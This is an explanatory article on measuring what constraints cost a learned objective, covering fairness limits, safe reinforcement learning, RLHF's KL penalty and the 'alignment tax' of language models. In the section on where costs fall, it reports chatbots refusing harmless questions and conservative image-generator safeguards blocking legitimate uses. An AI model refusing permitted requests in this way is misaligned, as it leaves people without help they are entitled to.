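# Measuring what constraints cost a learned objective: trade-off curves in fairness, safety and RLHF

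## What does it mean for a constraint to cost something?

Machine learning adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, until a measured score stops improving. That score is the primary objective. For a program that predicts people's incomes, it may be accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. For a simulated robot, it is the reward for reaching a target, and for a chatbot, it may be how helpful people find the answers. Developers usually have other requirements too. They may want the income predictor to have similar error rates for different racial groups, the robot to keep out of hazard zones, or the chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Each of these is a constraint, which requires a second measured quantity to stay below a limit.

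A constraint rules out some of the systems a developer could otherwise have built. If the best-scoring system is among them, the developer has to settle for a lower score, and the difference is the cost of the constraint. Writers on language models often assume this cost exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds the assumption into its definition of the "safety tax", which says that fine-tuning a model on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. Whether it does should be tested by experiment. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), calls for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. This is a better approach, but it is harder than it sounds because the scores of two trained models can differ for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

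### Limits and penalties

With a hard limit c on the constrained quantity g, training maximizes the primary objective f subject to g ≤ c. A penalty removes the limit, and training instead maximizes f − w·g, where w is a fixed weight.

In well-behaved (convex) problems, the right penalty weight gives the same result as a limit on g. But a weight sets only the exchange rate between f and g, so the developer learns the level of g after training instead of fixing it in advance. In an example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, and finding a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs.

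A penalty can also miss the right answer at every weight. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise a loss of cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.6. The lowest loss that meets the limit is 0.8, at the point where sin x is exactly 0.6. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the task to minimising cos x + w·sin x. For any w below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any w above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0, well below the limit, and the loss is 1.0. Since no weight produces a loss of 0.8, a researcher who tried only penalties would attribute to the constraint an extra 0.2 of loss that came from the penalty method.

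The usual remedy is to adjust the weight during training. In the Lagrangian approach, the weight, now called a "multiplier", rises while the system breaks the limit and falls while the system is within it. With a suitable rule for updating the multiplier, Ramirez and colleagues recover the constrained solution of the cosine problem at every limit they tested.

### Three settings

In fair classification, the constraint is typically a limit on the gap in error rates between groups. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained thousands of models on US census data, including an income-prediction task with 1.6 million rows, and compared the four largest racial groups. Their constraint, equalized odds, applies separately to people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative. Within each set, the rate of positive predictions may differ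 between any two racial groups by at most r, which is called the relaxation. Setting r to 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points.

Safe reinforcement learning puts the limit on accumulated harm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of simulated robots that collect reward for doing a task and a separate charge for hitting obstacles, speeding, or touching the ground with a leg that should stay raised. The field calls this charge "cost", so here "episode cost" means the accumulated charge, and "cost of the constraint" means the reward that a robot gives up to keep the charge down. A policy, the robot's learned rule for choosing actions, counts as safe in CRAX when its episode cost stays below 25. The benchmark includes PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the charge and so serves as the unconstrained reference. It also includes two variants: PPOCost,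 which applies a fixed penalty by subtracting the charge from the reward, and PPOLag, which learns a multiplier for the charge to meet the limit.

A limit of 25 applies to the average charge per episode, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), which uses the same limit on episodes of up to 1,000 steps, describes a policy with no charge in 90 episodes out of 100 and a charge of 100 in the other ten. Its mean charge is 10, well under the limit, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit.

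In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well with the reward model. The constraint limits how far the language model drifts from the model it started as. KL divergence measures that drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. Most developers impose the constraint as a penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the learned reward minus a weighted KL divergence as the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the weight "prices movement away from the reference distribution". RLHF developers therefore choose how heavily to penalise drift and then see how much drift results,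 while a fairness team with a five-point limit fixes the limit first and then finds out how much the objective would improve if the limit were loosened slightly.

### The curve, the cost and the price

Let V(c) be the best value of the primary objective that any available system can reach while it keeps the constrained quantity at or below c. Plotting V(c) against c gives the trade-off curve, or frontier. Write V(unconstrained) for the best value with no limit at all. Then:

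cost of the constraint at c = V(unconstrained) − V(c)

price at c = the slope of V at c

The cost of a limit is the total performance lost by imposing it, and the price is the slope of the trade-off curve, or how much more is lost per unit of tightening. If the slope is 0.2, moving the limit on an error gap from 5 points to 4 loses about 0.2 points of accuracy. Neither number can be negative, because loosening a limit only adds systems to choose from, so the best of them cannot get worse.

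A constraint can have a large total cost and a small marginal cost, or the reverse, depending on the shape of the trade-off curve. A statement like "fairness costs two points of accuracy" therefore means little without the limit at which the cost was measured. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) show in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* that accuracy can even drop abruptly along the curve.

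In the Lagrangian approach, the multiplier estimates how much the lowest achievable loss rises per unit of tightening the constraint. In the cosine problem, the lowest permitted loss at limit c is √(1 − c²). At c = 0.6, this loss rises by about 0.75 per unit of tightening, and the multiplier at that solution is also 0.75. Tightening the limit from 0.60 to 0.59 therefore adds about 0.0075 to the loss. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves more generally, under stated assumptions, that the optimal multiplier is a subgradient (a slope extended to curves with corners) of the best value as a function of the limit. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) notes that when the multiplier is zero, relaxing the constraint has no effect on the best value. A developer can therefore estimate the rate from one run, without tracing the curve, provided the run came close to the best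 solution and didn't stall before reaching it.

"Any available system" also needs defining. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, define the fairness frontier as the highest accuracy over all possible classifiers, given perfect knowledge of the data distribution. When the fairness limits are loosened to 1, they no longer bind, and the frontier equals the accuracy of the best classifier that the input features allow. A team with ten thousand examples and a fixed computing budget works below this frontier, and may reasonably want the curve for what it can achieve with those resources. The same constraint can reduce accuracy by different amounts on the two curves.

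### What a reported loss contains

Nobody observes V directly. A researcher observes the score U of an unconstrained model and the score A of a constrained one, and reports U − A as the cost. Adding and subtracting the two true values shows what is in that number:

U − A = [V(unconstrained) − V(c)] + [V(c) − A] − [V(unconstrained) − U]

The first bracket is the cost on the true curve. V(c) − A is the method gap, the part of the loss that a better training method would remove while still meeting the constraint. The last bracket is the same kind of gap for the unconstrained model. It is subtracted, so a badly trained baseline lowers the measured cost of the constraint. U and A also contain measurement error because they come from finite test sets and a handful of training runs.

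Suppose the best possible unconstrained model scores 85.0% on some task. One team trains a model under a fairness limit, gets 82.0%, and reports that fairness cost 3 points. Another team uses a better training method under the same limit and gets 84.5%. Ignoring measurement error, the second result shows that the true cost is at most 0.5 points, so at least 2.5 of the 3 points were method gap. The true cost could be lower still, and a model that met the limit and scored 84.8% would show that it is at most 0.2 points.

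A single constrained run therefore gives only an upper bound on the cost. Equivalently, Wang and colleagues note that training algorithms for fair classification give only lower bounds on the frontier. An upper bound on the frontier requires a mathematical argument about what the data permit, which they supply for fairness, and the true curve lies between the two bounds. Wang and colleagues call a classifier's distance from the frontier "epistemic discrimination", which is the same as the method gap.

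The upper bound also depends on the baseline. Suppose a further search finds an unconstrained model that scores 86.0%. The bound on the cost rises from 0.5 to 1.5 points, although the constrained models have not changed. The 2.5-point method gap stays the same because it compares two models at the same limit. On real census data, Cruz and Hardt found fairness methods with higher test accuracy than the unconstrained models of the same type. Taken literally, this gives the constraint a negative cost, which the definition forbids. They suggest compute as one reason. A leading fairness method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model, so the unconstrained model may have had too little compute for the comparison to be even. They also criticise comparisons between methods that allow different relaxations. If one model meets a two-point gap and another a ten-point gap, the difference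 in their accuracy reflects both the methods and their different positions on the curve.

Safety training of language models provides a case similar to the invented one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, gave safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already tuned to follow instructions by its developer. On IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, the score fell from 64.33 to 51.94 under a standard two-stage recipe. It fell only to 63.96 under a modified recipe, which removes from each safety update the part that would disturb general abilities. Safety was similar under both recipes, with two of the four safety scores about 2 points lower under the modified one and the other two slightly higher. So about 12 of the 12.4 points lost were method gap. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, the score fell from 73.50 to 72.14 under the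 standard recipe and to 70.64 under the modified one. The tightest bounds on the constraint's effect on the two tests therefore come from two different models, and no one has shown that a single model can achieve both scores.

### The choice of baseline

At least three models could serve as the unconstrained baseline for a language model: the base model, trained only to predict text; the instruction-tuned model that enters safety training; and the best model that the same effort could have produced with no safety requirement. The choice of baseline can change the sign of the measured cost. In another invented case, a safety-trained model scores 69 on a question-answering test, the base model scored 58, and the instruction-tuned model scored 70. The best model tuned without the requirement would have scored 73. Safety training seems to have cost −11 points relative to the base model, but the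 cost is 1 point relative to the instruction-tuned model and 4 points relative to that best model.

Published definitions disagree on which model to measure from. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) measures the tax on reasoning from the reasoning model just before safety training. Sun and colleagues' equation for the alignment tax starts from the pre-trained model, but they report results measured from the instruction-tuned one. That model already scored 44.83 on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, before their safety training began, so some of the constraint was already in place and their results leave out any ability already lost to it. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes a sensible minimum, which is to state the reference model and measure the lost capability at a fixed level of safety.

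Only one of the three baselines, the best model tuned without the requirement, matches V(unconstrained). Researchers are least likely to have this one, because someone must pay to train it. Comparing against the instruction-tuned model shows only what one stage of training did to one model, which is often worth knowing. The base model is a poor baseline for measuring how much usefulness a safety requirement removes, because instruction tuning adds so much that it can hide a real loss.

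### Where the cost falls

A constraint can lower a model's test scores, make the model more expensive to develop, or delay its deployment. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, called these performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post in circulation by January 2023. He roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The training pipeline took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse data and code.

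Leike also suggests converting lost performance into computing power. If an aligned model must generate two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice the compute, a tax of 100%. Because compute has a price, the conversion expresses the loss in money, which helps a company decide whether to accept it. The conversion works only where extra attempts can recover the lost ability.

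Reducing one of these costs can increase another. Sun and colleagues' modified recipe for protecting general abilities lengthened one stage of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general-purpose data, an older way to protect them, took 4 hours 5 minutes. Test scores alone would show the recovered ability but not the longer training time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts implementation difficulty as part of a safety technique's tax, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that fit their existing pipelines.

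A constraint can also impose a cost on the people whom the system refuses. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question about medication, its score on a mathematics exam may not change, and the whole cost falls on the person who asked. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose conservative safety measures at launch made some legitimate uses harder. Part of this cost, too, can be method gap. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move from training models to refuse suspicious requests outright to training them to help as far as a safe answer allows. Helpfulness rose substantially, with safety similar or better, so some of the older models' refusals were due to the training method rather than the safety constraint itself.

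## What decides whether a constraint is cheap or expensive?

A constraint doesn't reduce performance if the best unconstrained model already meets it. Suppose the most accurate income predictor has a three-point gap in error rates between racial groups. That model already meets a five-point limit on the gap, so imposing the limit doesn't lower accuracy. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) proves, for a broad class of fairness measures, that a limit causes no loss of accuracy if the most accurate possible classifier already meets it. Developers can get a rough idea of whether this applies to them by measuring the constrained quantity on their best unconstrained model. If that model breaks the limit, they will have to give up some performance, though the first steps toward the limit often reduce it very little.

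### Small steps from a flat optimum

A model with a single adjustable number θ and a loss of ½θ² has its lowest loss, 0, at θ = 0. If θ must be at least c, where c > 0, the best choice is θ = c. The constraint then raises the loss by ½c², and its shadow price, the rate at which the loss rises as c increases, is c. A limit of c = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005, while a limit ten times as large, c = 1, raises it by 0.5, a hundred times as much.

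When a constraint moves a model away from the minimum of a smooth loss, the loss rises slowly at first because the curve is flat at its lowest point. Almost any smooth loss looks like a parabola near its minimum, even in models with billions of parameters, so the increase is second-order, meaning that it grows with the square of the step. If the loss has curvature k in the direction of the step, a step of length c raises it by about ½kc². With k = 100, a step of only 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, so a small step has a small effect only if the loss doesn't curve too sharply in that direction.

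When a model predicts a quantity such as salary, closing half the gap between two groups can add only a quarter as much error as closing all of it. Suppose the model's average prediction is $10,000 higher for one group than for another of the same size, and a rule requires equal averages. Lowering every prediction in the first group by $5,000 and raising every prediction in the second by $5,000 satisfies the rule. If the original predictions were the best possible, shifting them by s thousand dollars adds s² to the mean squared error, so closing the whole gap adds 25 and closing half of it adds 6.25. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) develops a general theory of such partial corrections, ranging from no constraint to full demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group membership.

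The argument fails when the optimum is a sharp corner. If the loss is |θ| instead of ½θ², a limit of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss, twenty times as much as in the smooth case, and the loss rises by 1 per unit of tightening from the first step. In the cosine problem described earlier, the first step adds the most to the loss. The unconstrained optimum is at the end of the permitted range of x, where the loss is still sloping but sin x is flat, so lowering the limit on sin x from 1 to 0.99 requires a large move in x. That adds 0.14 to the loss, compared with 0.0075 for the step from 0.60 to 0.59.

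Discrete choices can also make reward drop suddenly as a constraint tightens. Suppose a robot can reach its target either through a hazard zone or by a long detour. It can't take part of the detour, so its reward falls all at once when a limit rules out the hazard zone. If the limit applies only to average harm, though, the robot can take the short route in some episodes and the detour in others, so its average reward falls linearly as the limit tightens.

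The same method works for classifiers. Menon and Williamson prove that the frontier is convex if a classifier can decide some cases by lottery and fairness is measured as the difference in selection rates, the shares of each group that get the favourable decision. On a convex frontier, each equal step in tightening the limit lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before, and accuracy can't suddenly drop partway along. The classifiers in which Tang and colleagues found sudden drops do not use lotteries. A lottery may be hard to justify to a rejected applicant, so these drops can matter in practice.

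### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

A developer may also be able to meet a constraint without losing accuracy by choosing a different model. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, explain that different random starting values, training examples or input features can produce models with practically the same accuracy that decide differently about some people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for this disagreement. If two loan models are both right 85% of the time but approve different people, one may have a smaller gap in approval rates between groups, and the lender can use that one. US lenders have a legal reason to look for such a model, because a firm can be liable if it refuses an equally effective policy that does less harm to a protected group.

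In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much models trained on the same data differ. They drew 3,000-row samples from public datasets used to study lending, employment and mortgages, and trained 5,000 models on each sample. They scored every model on the full dataset so that noise from small test sets would not inflate the differences. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Choosing the model with the smallest gap generally reduced accuracy very little. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

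A developer should expect to gain less than that 20% spread, because it compares the worst of thousands of models with the best. Real developers start somewhere in the middle and must choose using noisy estimates of each model's gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) simulates this by training up to 100 models, picking the one with the smallest gap on held-out data, and checking it on a separate test set. On Adult, a standard income dataset, the gap fell by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and at most 1 for random forests. Usefulness to the firm rose slightly for random forests and fell slightly for the other two types. On German Credit, with only 1,000 records, no method reduced the gap by more than 1.4 points. Hays and colleagues also expect less variation between models trained on the much larger datasets that lenders use.

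Searching directly for a fair model works better than retraining in the hope of getting one. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate of p, the probability that a person's true label is positive. The most accurate rule predicts whichever label is more likely, and reversing that prediction loses |2p − 1| correct predictions on average. The loss is 0.9 at p = 0.95 but only 0.02 at p = 0.51. Their method therefore reverses the least certain predictions first, turning acceptances into rejections in the group with the higher selection rate and rejections into acceptances in the other group.

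This procedure removed the entire gap in selection rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a point on German Credit and on a dataset of 184,308 health records. On Adult, accuracy fell by slightly more than two points. The flat optimum again explains these results. If p ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, reversing the least certain acceptances for 2% of people lowers accuracy by 0.04 points, while reversing them for 10% lowers it by a full point.

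These accuracy losses are probably close to the smallest possible. Dai and colleagues allow any pattern of decisions, including some that ordinary training might never produce. Their method also uses group membership directly, and legal scholars disagree about when US law permits that. Choosing at random among the near-equal models gave much less fair results than searching for the fairest one. On large datasets, a typical model in the set also loses nearly as much accuracy as the developer allows. A company that accepts a two-point loss but ignores fairness when choosing a model could lose both points and gain little fairness.

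Some of these models could be made fairer without losing accuracy only because they were not very accurate to begin with. Black and colleagues prove that as models approach the most accurate possible predictor, they must also approach one another, provided the cases are more predictable than coin flips. This leaves less room to find a fairer model with the same accuracy.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* derives a threshold for how good the original model must be before a trade-off becomes unavoidable. It defines a model's usefulness U as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate. A rule that is at least as useful and has no gap in selection rates exists exactly when U is at or below

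U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group with a positive label, with group 1 having the larger share. For two groups of 500 people, of whom 60% and 40% would repay a loan, the threshold is 0.8 when λ = 1. A model that approves 85% of the people who would repay and 15% of those who would not scores 0.7, which is below the threshold, so a rule with no gap and no loss of usefulness exists. But the proof assumes that the rule can use the true outcomes, which a lender doesn't know in advance. The proof shows that a trade-off isn't mathematically inevitable, but a lender working from application forms may still face one.

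It is unclear whether more powerful models leave more room for such choices. Black and colleagues expect complex models to disagree more with one another because they are more sensitive to random choices in training. In clinical prediction tasks, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found less disagreement when extra capacity made models more accurate. Both can be true if extra capacity increases disagreement when the data are too sparse to determine the answer, and reduces it when the model uses that capacity to learn real patterns.

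Disagreement between models about individuals also doesn't guarantee that any of them will meet a constraint on groups, since two models might approve different women but the same number of them. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues are sceptical about how much fairness developers can gain by choosing among equally good models. If all the accurate models learn the same bias from the same records, picking a different one won't remove it.

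### When the objective and the constraint use the same information

The costs become large when the information that makes a model accurate is also what makes it break the constraint. Menon and Williamson describe this using two probabilities for a person with features x: η(x), the probability that the person's label is positive, and η̄(x), the probability that the person belongs to a particular group. Without a fairness constraint, the best classifier accepts everyone for whom η(x) exceeds a threshold c. With a constraint on selection rates, it accepts those for whom

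η(x) > c + λ(η̄(x) − c̄),

where c̄ is a fixed reference level and the weight λ depends on how strict the constraint is. When λ is positive, the classifier sets a higher bar for people whose features suggest membership of the group, and a lower bar for people whose features suggest the opposite. Each changed decision costs the distance between η(x) and c, so the total cost depends on how many decisions change and how confident the original ones were. If the features reveal little about group membership, the constraint has little effect.

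In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, a feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the label is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to group A when x is above t. If t = 0, group membership and the label are identical, so a perfectly accurate classifier accepts everyone in group A and nobody else. Equalising the two groups' selection rates then lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

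If t = 0.5, group A contains a quarter of the population. All its members have positive labels, as do a third of the people outside it, so the gap is 67 points. Rejecting two thirds of group A closes the gap but lowers accuracy by 17 points. Accuracy falls by 0.25 points for each point of gap closed, compared with 0.5 when the group and the label coincided.

The trade-off curve in this example is a straight line because every label is certain and each reversed decision loses one correct prediction. Menon and Williamson then let η rise gradually with x, which makes some people borderline cases and turns the line into a curve. The overlap between label and group determines how many decisions must change, and the number of borderline cases determines how much accuracy the first changes lose. A developer can estimate both before training a constrained model by fitting one ordinary model to predict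 the label and another to predict the group.

### A geometric frontier for language models

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to reduce the overlap between safety and ability in a language model to a single angle. A language model represents text internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. Young assumes that moving this vector in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model better at some task. The angle between the two directions is α. Training shifts the vector by δ, whose length can be at most B. This limit stands in for the KL penalty described earlier.

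The frontier follows from school geometry. Only the part of δ that lies in the plane of the two directions matters, so draw that plane with the capability direction along the horizontal axis. If the shift is (x, y), the capability change ΔC is x, and the safety change ΔS is x cos α + y sin α. Once x is fixed, the budget allows y to be at most √(B² − x²), and using all of it gives the most safety. Therefore:

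ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose α = 120° and B = 1, so cos α = −0.5 and sin α ≈ 0.87. The table shows four points on the frontier.

| Use of the budget | Safety change | Capability change | Cost relative to the highest possible capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise capability | −0.50 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Keep safety at its starting level | 0 | +0.87 | 0.13 |
| Keep capability at its starting level | +0.87 | 0 | 1.00 |
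| Maximise safety | +1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

A developer can gain 0.87 of safety without making the model less capable than it was. Gaining the last 0.13 requires giving up 0.5 of capability, with diminishing returns. The first 0.25 of capability given up adds about 0.10 of safety, and the next 0.25 adds less than 0.04.

The 0.87 gain in safety requires no loss of capability relative to the starting model, but the same budget could have raised capability by 1.00. That much safety therefore means giving up 1.00 of capability relative to the best unconstrained model. The table also shows the second-order effect, since a developer who starts by maximising capability can recover the first 0.5 of safety by giving up only 0.13 of capability.

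Young's interpretation of the angle conflicts with the formula. At α = 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, but Young describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which nearly every gain in safety reduces capability by an equal amount. In the formula, the two goals help each other at any angle below 90°. At 60°, for example, using the whole budget for safety also raises capability by 0.5. At 90°, maximising safety leaves capability unchanged, although the two goals still compete for the same budget. Above 90° they conflict, most directly at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC.

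Young's proposed "tax rate" hides this difference because it is the square of cos α. It is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, even though maximising safety improves capability in one case and damages it in the other. Young notes that a gain in capability can sometimes "subsidise" safety, but the tax rate doesn't show when this happens. Predicting how safety training will affect a task requires the signed value of cos α.

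A similar problem affects Young's result about two safety goals that pull a capability in opposite directions. A restriction can't improve the trade-off between the goals, because every shift it permits was already available, but Young concludes that holding the capability fixed strictly improves it. Suppose the two goals are at right angles, and their cosines with the capability direction are 0.5 and −0.5. With B = 1, the largest equal gain in both goals is 0.71, whether or not the capability is fixed. Young's measure rises from 0.71 to 0.82 only because it divides each gain by the largest gain possible in that goal, which the restriction reduces.

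### Would larger models pay less?

Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with a model's width, the number of entries in its internal vectors. Researchers think that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts must overlap slightly. If their directions are random, the squared cosine between two of them averages 1/d in a model of width d. With m′ capabilities unrelated to safety, the predicted tax rate is approximately

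τ = τ₀ + m′/d,

where τ₀ comes from capabilities that are inherently related to safety. Take 100 unrelated capabilities and τ₀ = 0.25. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers the second term from 0.024 to 0.012, but the 0.25 remains. If wider models also acquire unrelated capabilities in proportion to their width, the second term doesn't shrink either.

Young's example of an inherent overlap is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation does. Knowledge of chemistry may also be hard to separate from knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. The proposed test measures the tax rate for each task across a family of models of different widths. If the rate keeps falling as width increases, the overlap was accidental, and if it levels off, the overlap is inherent. The missing sign matters here too, because two random directions are as likely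 to form an angle of less than 90° as more, so accidental overlaps should help about as often as they hurt.

All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes each concept as a direction. Some evidence supports it, including experiments in which a single direction controlled whether a model refused a request. But safety involves more than refusal, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns that finding localised refusal components does not show that safety as a whole is a separable part of the model. Young also acknowledges that the analysis holds only for small changes and describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover an attacker searching for the worst case.

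Young reports no experiments, and no one appears to have published a test of the angle or width predictions. Young lists earlier results that fit the theory, such as the small losses from safety training restricted to a few directions, but does not count them as evidence because other theories with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured how preference training affected three tasks. Performance on extracting information stayed within five points of its starting level, performance on producing JSON, a structured data format, fell slightly, and performance on a routing task fell severely. Young's theory predicts that losses will differ between tasks, but so would almost any other theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure the angles before training, predict which tasks will improve and which will get worse, and then train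 the model to check those predictions.

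## How much accuracy do fairness constraints cost?

Researchers disagree about whether fairness reduces accuracy much, partly because they use the word "fairness" for several different constraints. On the same data, one of these constraints can leave accuracy unchanged while another lowers it by ten points.

### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A, where 60 people would repay, and 100 from group B, where 40 would. The lender's model approves 48 of the 60 repayers in group A and 28 of the 40 in group B. It also approves 8 of the 40 non-repayers in group A and 12 of the 60 in group B. It is right about 156 of the 200 applicants, or 78%. The table shows how far the model is from meeting each definition of fairness.

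| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (or statistical parity) | Share of all applicants approved | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| Equal opportunity | Recall: the share of repayers approved | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Equalized odds | Recall and the false positive rate: the share of non-repayers approved | 80% and 20% | 70% and 20% | 10 points (the larger difference) |

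If the lender's model were perfect, it would approve exactly the 100 people who would repay. Recall would be 100% and the false positive rate 0% in both groups, so the model would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds without losing accuracy. But it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Each wrong decision can close that 20-point gap by only one point, so demographic parity would require 20 wrong decisions and lower accuracy from 100% to 90%.

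Demographic parity therefore necessarily makes an accurate model less accurate when the groups differ in their base rates, the shares of people with a positive label. The other two definitions reduce accuracy when the model predicts less well for one group than for another.

### Four public programmes

The best evidence that the loss of accuracy can be negligible comes from *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020). They studied four problems in which a programme has too few places for everyone who needs help. Three came from their work with government agencies, and they built the fourth from public data on DonorsChoose, a site where US teachers raise money for classroom projects.

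| Programme | What the model predicts | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
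| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

In each case the model ranks people, buildings or projects by risk, and the programme selects the top k. The primary objective is precision, the share of those selected that turn out to have the predicted problem. The fairness constraint is equal recall across groups, because the worst mistake in a programme that offers help is to miss someone who needs it.

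Rodolfa and colleagues met the constraint by giving each group its own risk threshold. They trained models on one cohort and used the next cohort to calculate how many of the k places each group needed for equal recall. They then retrained on the newer data and applied the same division of places to a later cohort. This is a harder test than adjusting thresholds and measuring the result on the same people, because a division that works one year may fail the next. They repeated the procedure over five to ten periods for each programme.

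Before the adjustment, recall differed by 50% between racial groups in the Kansas programme and by as much as 250% between groups of students in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes. None of the changes was statistically significant, although tests on so few cohorts could miss a small loss. In an earlier experiment on one Kansas cohort, the researchers adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. All the unadjusted models had significant disparities, so choosing the fairest of them would still have left a significant disparity.

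An invented example shows why the loss can be so small. A programme has 500 places, and equalising recall means moving some of them from group A to group B. If ten people with a risk of 0.42 lose their places to ten with a risk of 0.40, the programme can expect to reach 0.2 fewer people in need, and precision falls by 0.04 percentage points (0.2/500). If instead 100 people with a risk of 0.60 lose their places to 100 with a risk of 0.30, the programme can expect to reach 30 fewer, and precision falls by 6 points.

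As with other small steps away from an optimum, the first exchanges reduce accuracy only slightly, because the last person admitted from group A and the first person left out from group B have almost the same risk. Later exchanges reduce it more.

Suppose each group contains 1,500 people in need, and the programme reaches 150 of them in group A and 100 in group B. Recall is 10% in group A and 6.7% in group B, a disparity of 50%. If the people who lose places have an average risk of 0.42 and those who gain them 0.38, moving about 62 places from group A to group B brings recall to roughly 8.3% in both groups. The programme then reaches 2.5 fewer people in need, and precision falls by half a percentage point.

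A large disparity took few exchanges to remove because the programme reaches only a small share of the people in need. In El Salvador about 75,000 of the 300,000 students in a yearly cohort drop out, so 10,000 places can reach at most 13% of them. If recall were 9% in one group and 3% in the other, it would be 200% higher in the first group, but the gap would be only six percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues report disparities as ratios, which can look much larger than the differences in points reported by most of the other research in this section.

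Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that fairness constraints would reduce accuracy more under two conditions. The first is a programme with more places, which reaches further down the ranking, where fewer people are in need and closing a gap takes more exchanges. The second is a model that predicts much worse for one group. Varying the number of places in the Kansas programme made no visible difference to precision, but the county could still help only a small part of the population.

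Some complex methods did worse than simply using separate thresholds. One approach picked the best model for each group and combined their selections, but it balanced recall less reliably for Hispanic residents, who made up 11% of the Kansas cohorts. The researchers think it overfitted, choosing models that scored well on a small group by chance. When they resampled the data so that more than 20% of residents were Hispanic, the approach became competitive. Another method imposed the fairness constraint during training, but on the classifier's own decisions rather than on a list of exactly 500 people. Its top 500 were no fairer than those of an ordinary model.

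### One accurate model and many fairness methods

Cruz and Hardt tested the same simple idea, adjusting the thresholds of a finished model (postprocessing), on a much larger scale. They compared it with preprocessing, which changes the data before training, and inprocessing, which changes the training itself. Hundreds of papers have proposed methods of these two kinds as improvements on postprocessing.

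Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods: four ordinary learning algorithms on their own, and 16 pairings of such algorithms with five fairness methods. For each evaluation, they trained 50 versions of each method with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models. The 11 evaluations, which produced 11,000 models in all, were five census tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two groups, and one task based on a survey of medical spending.

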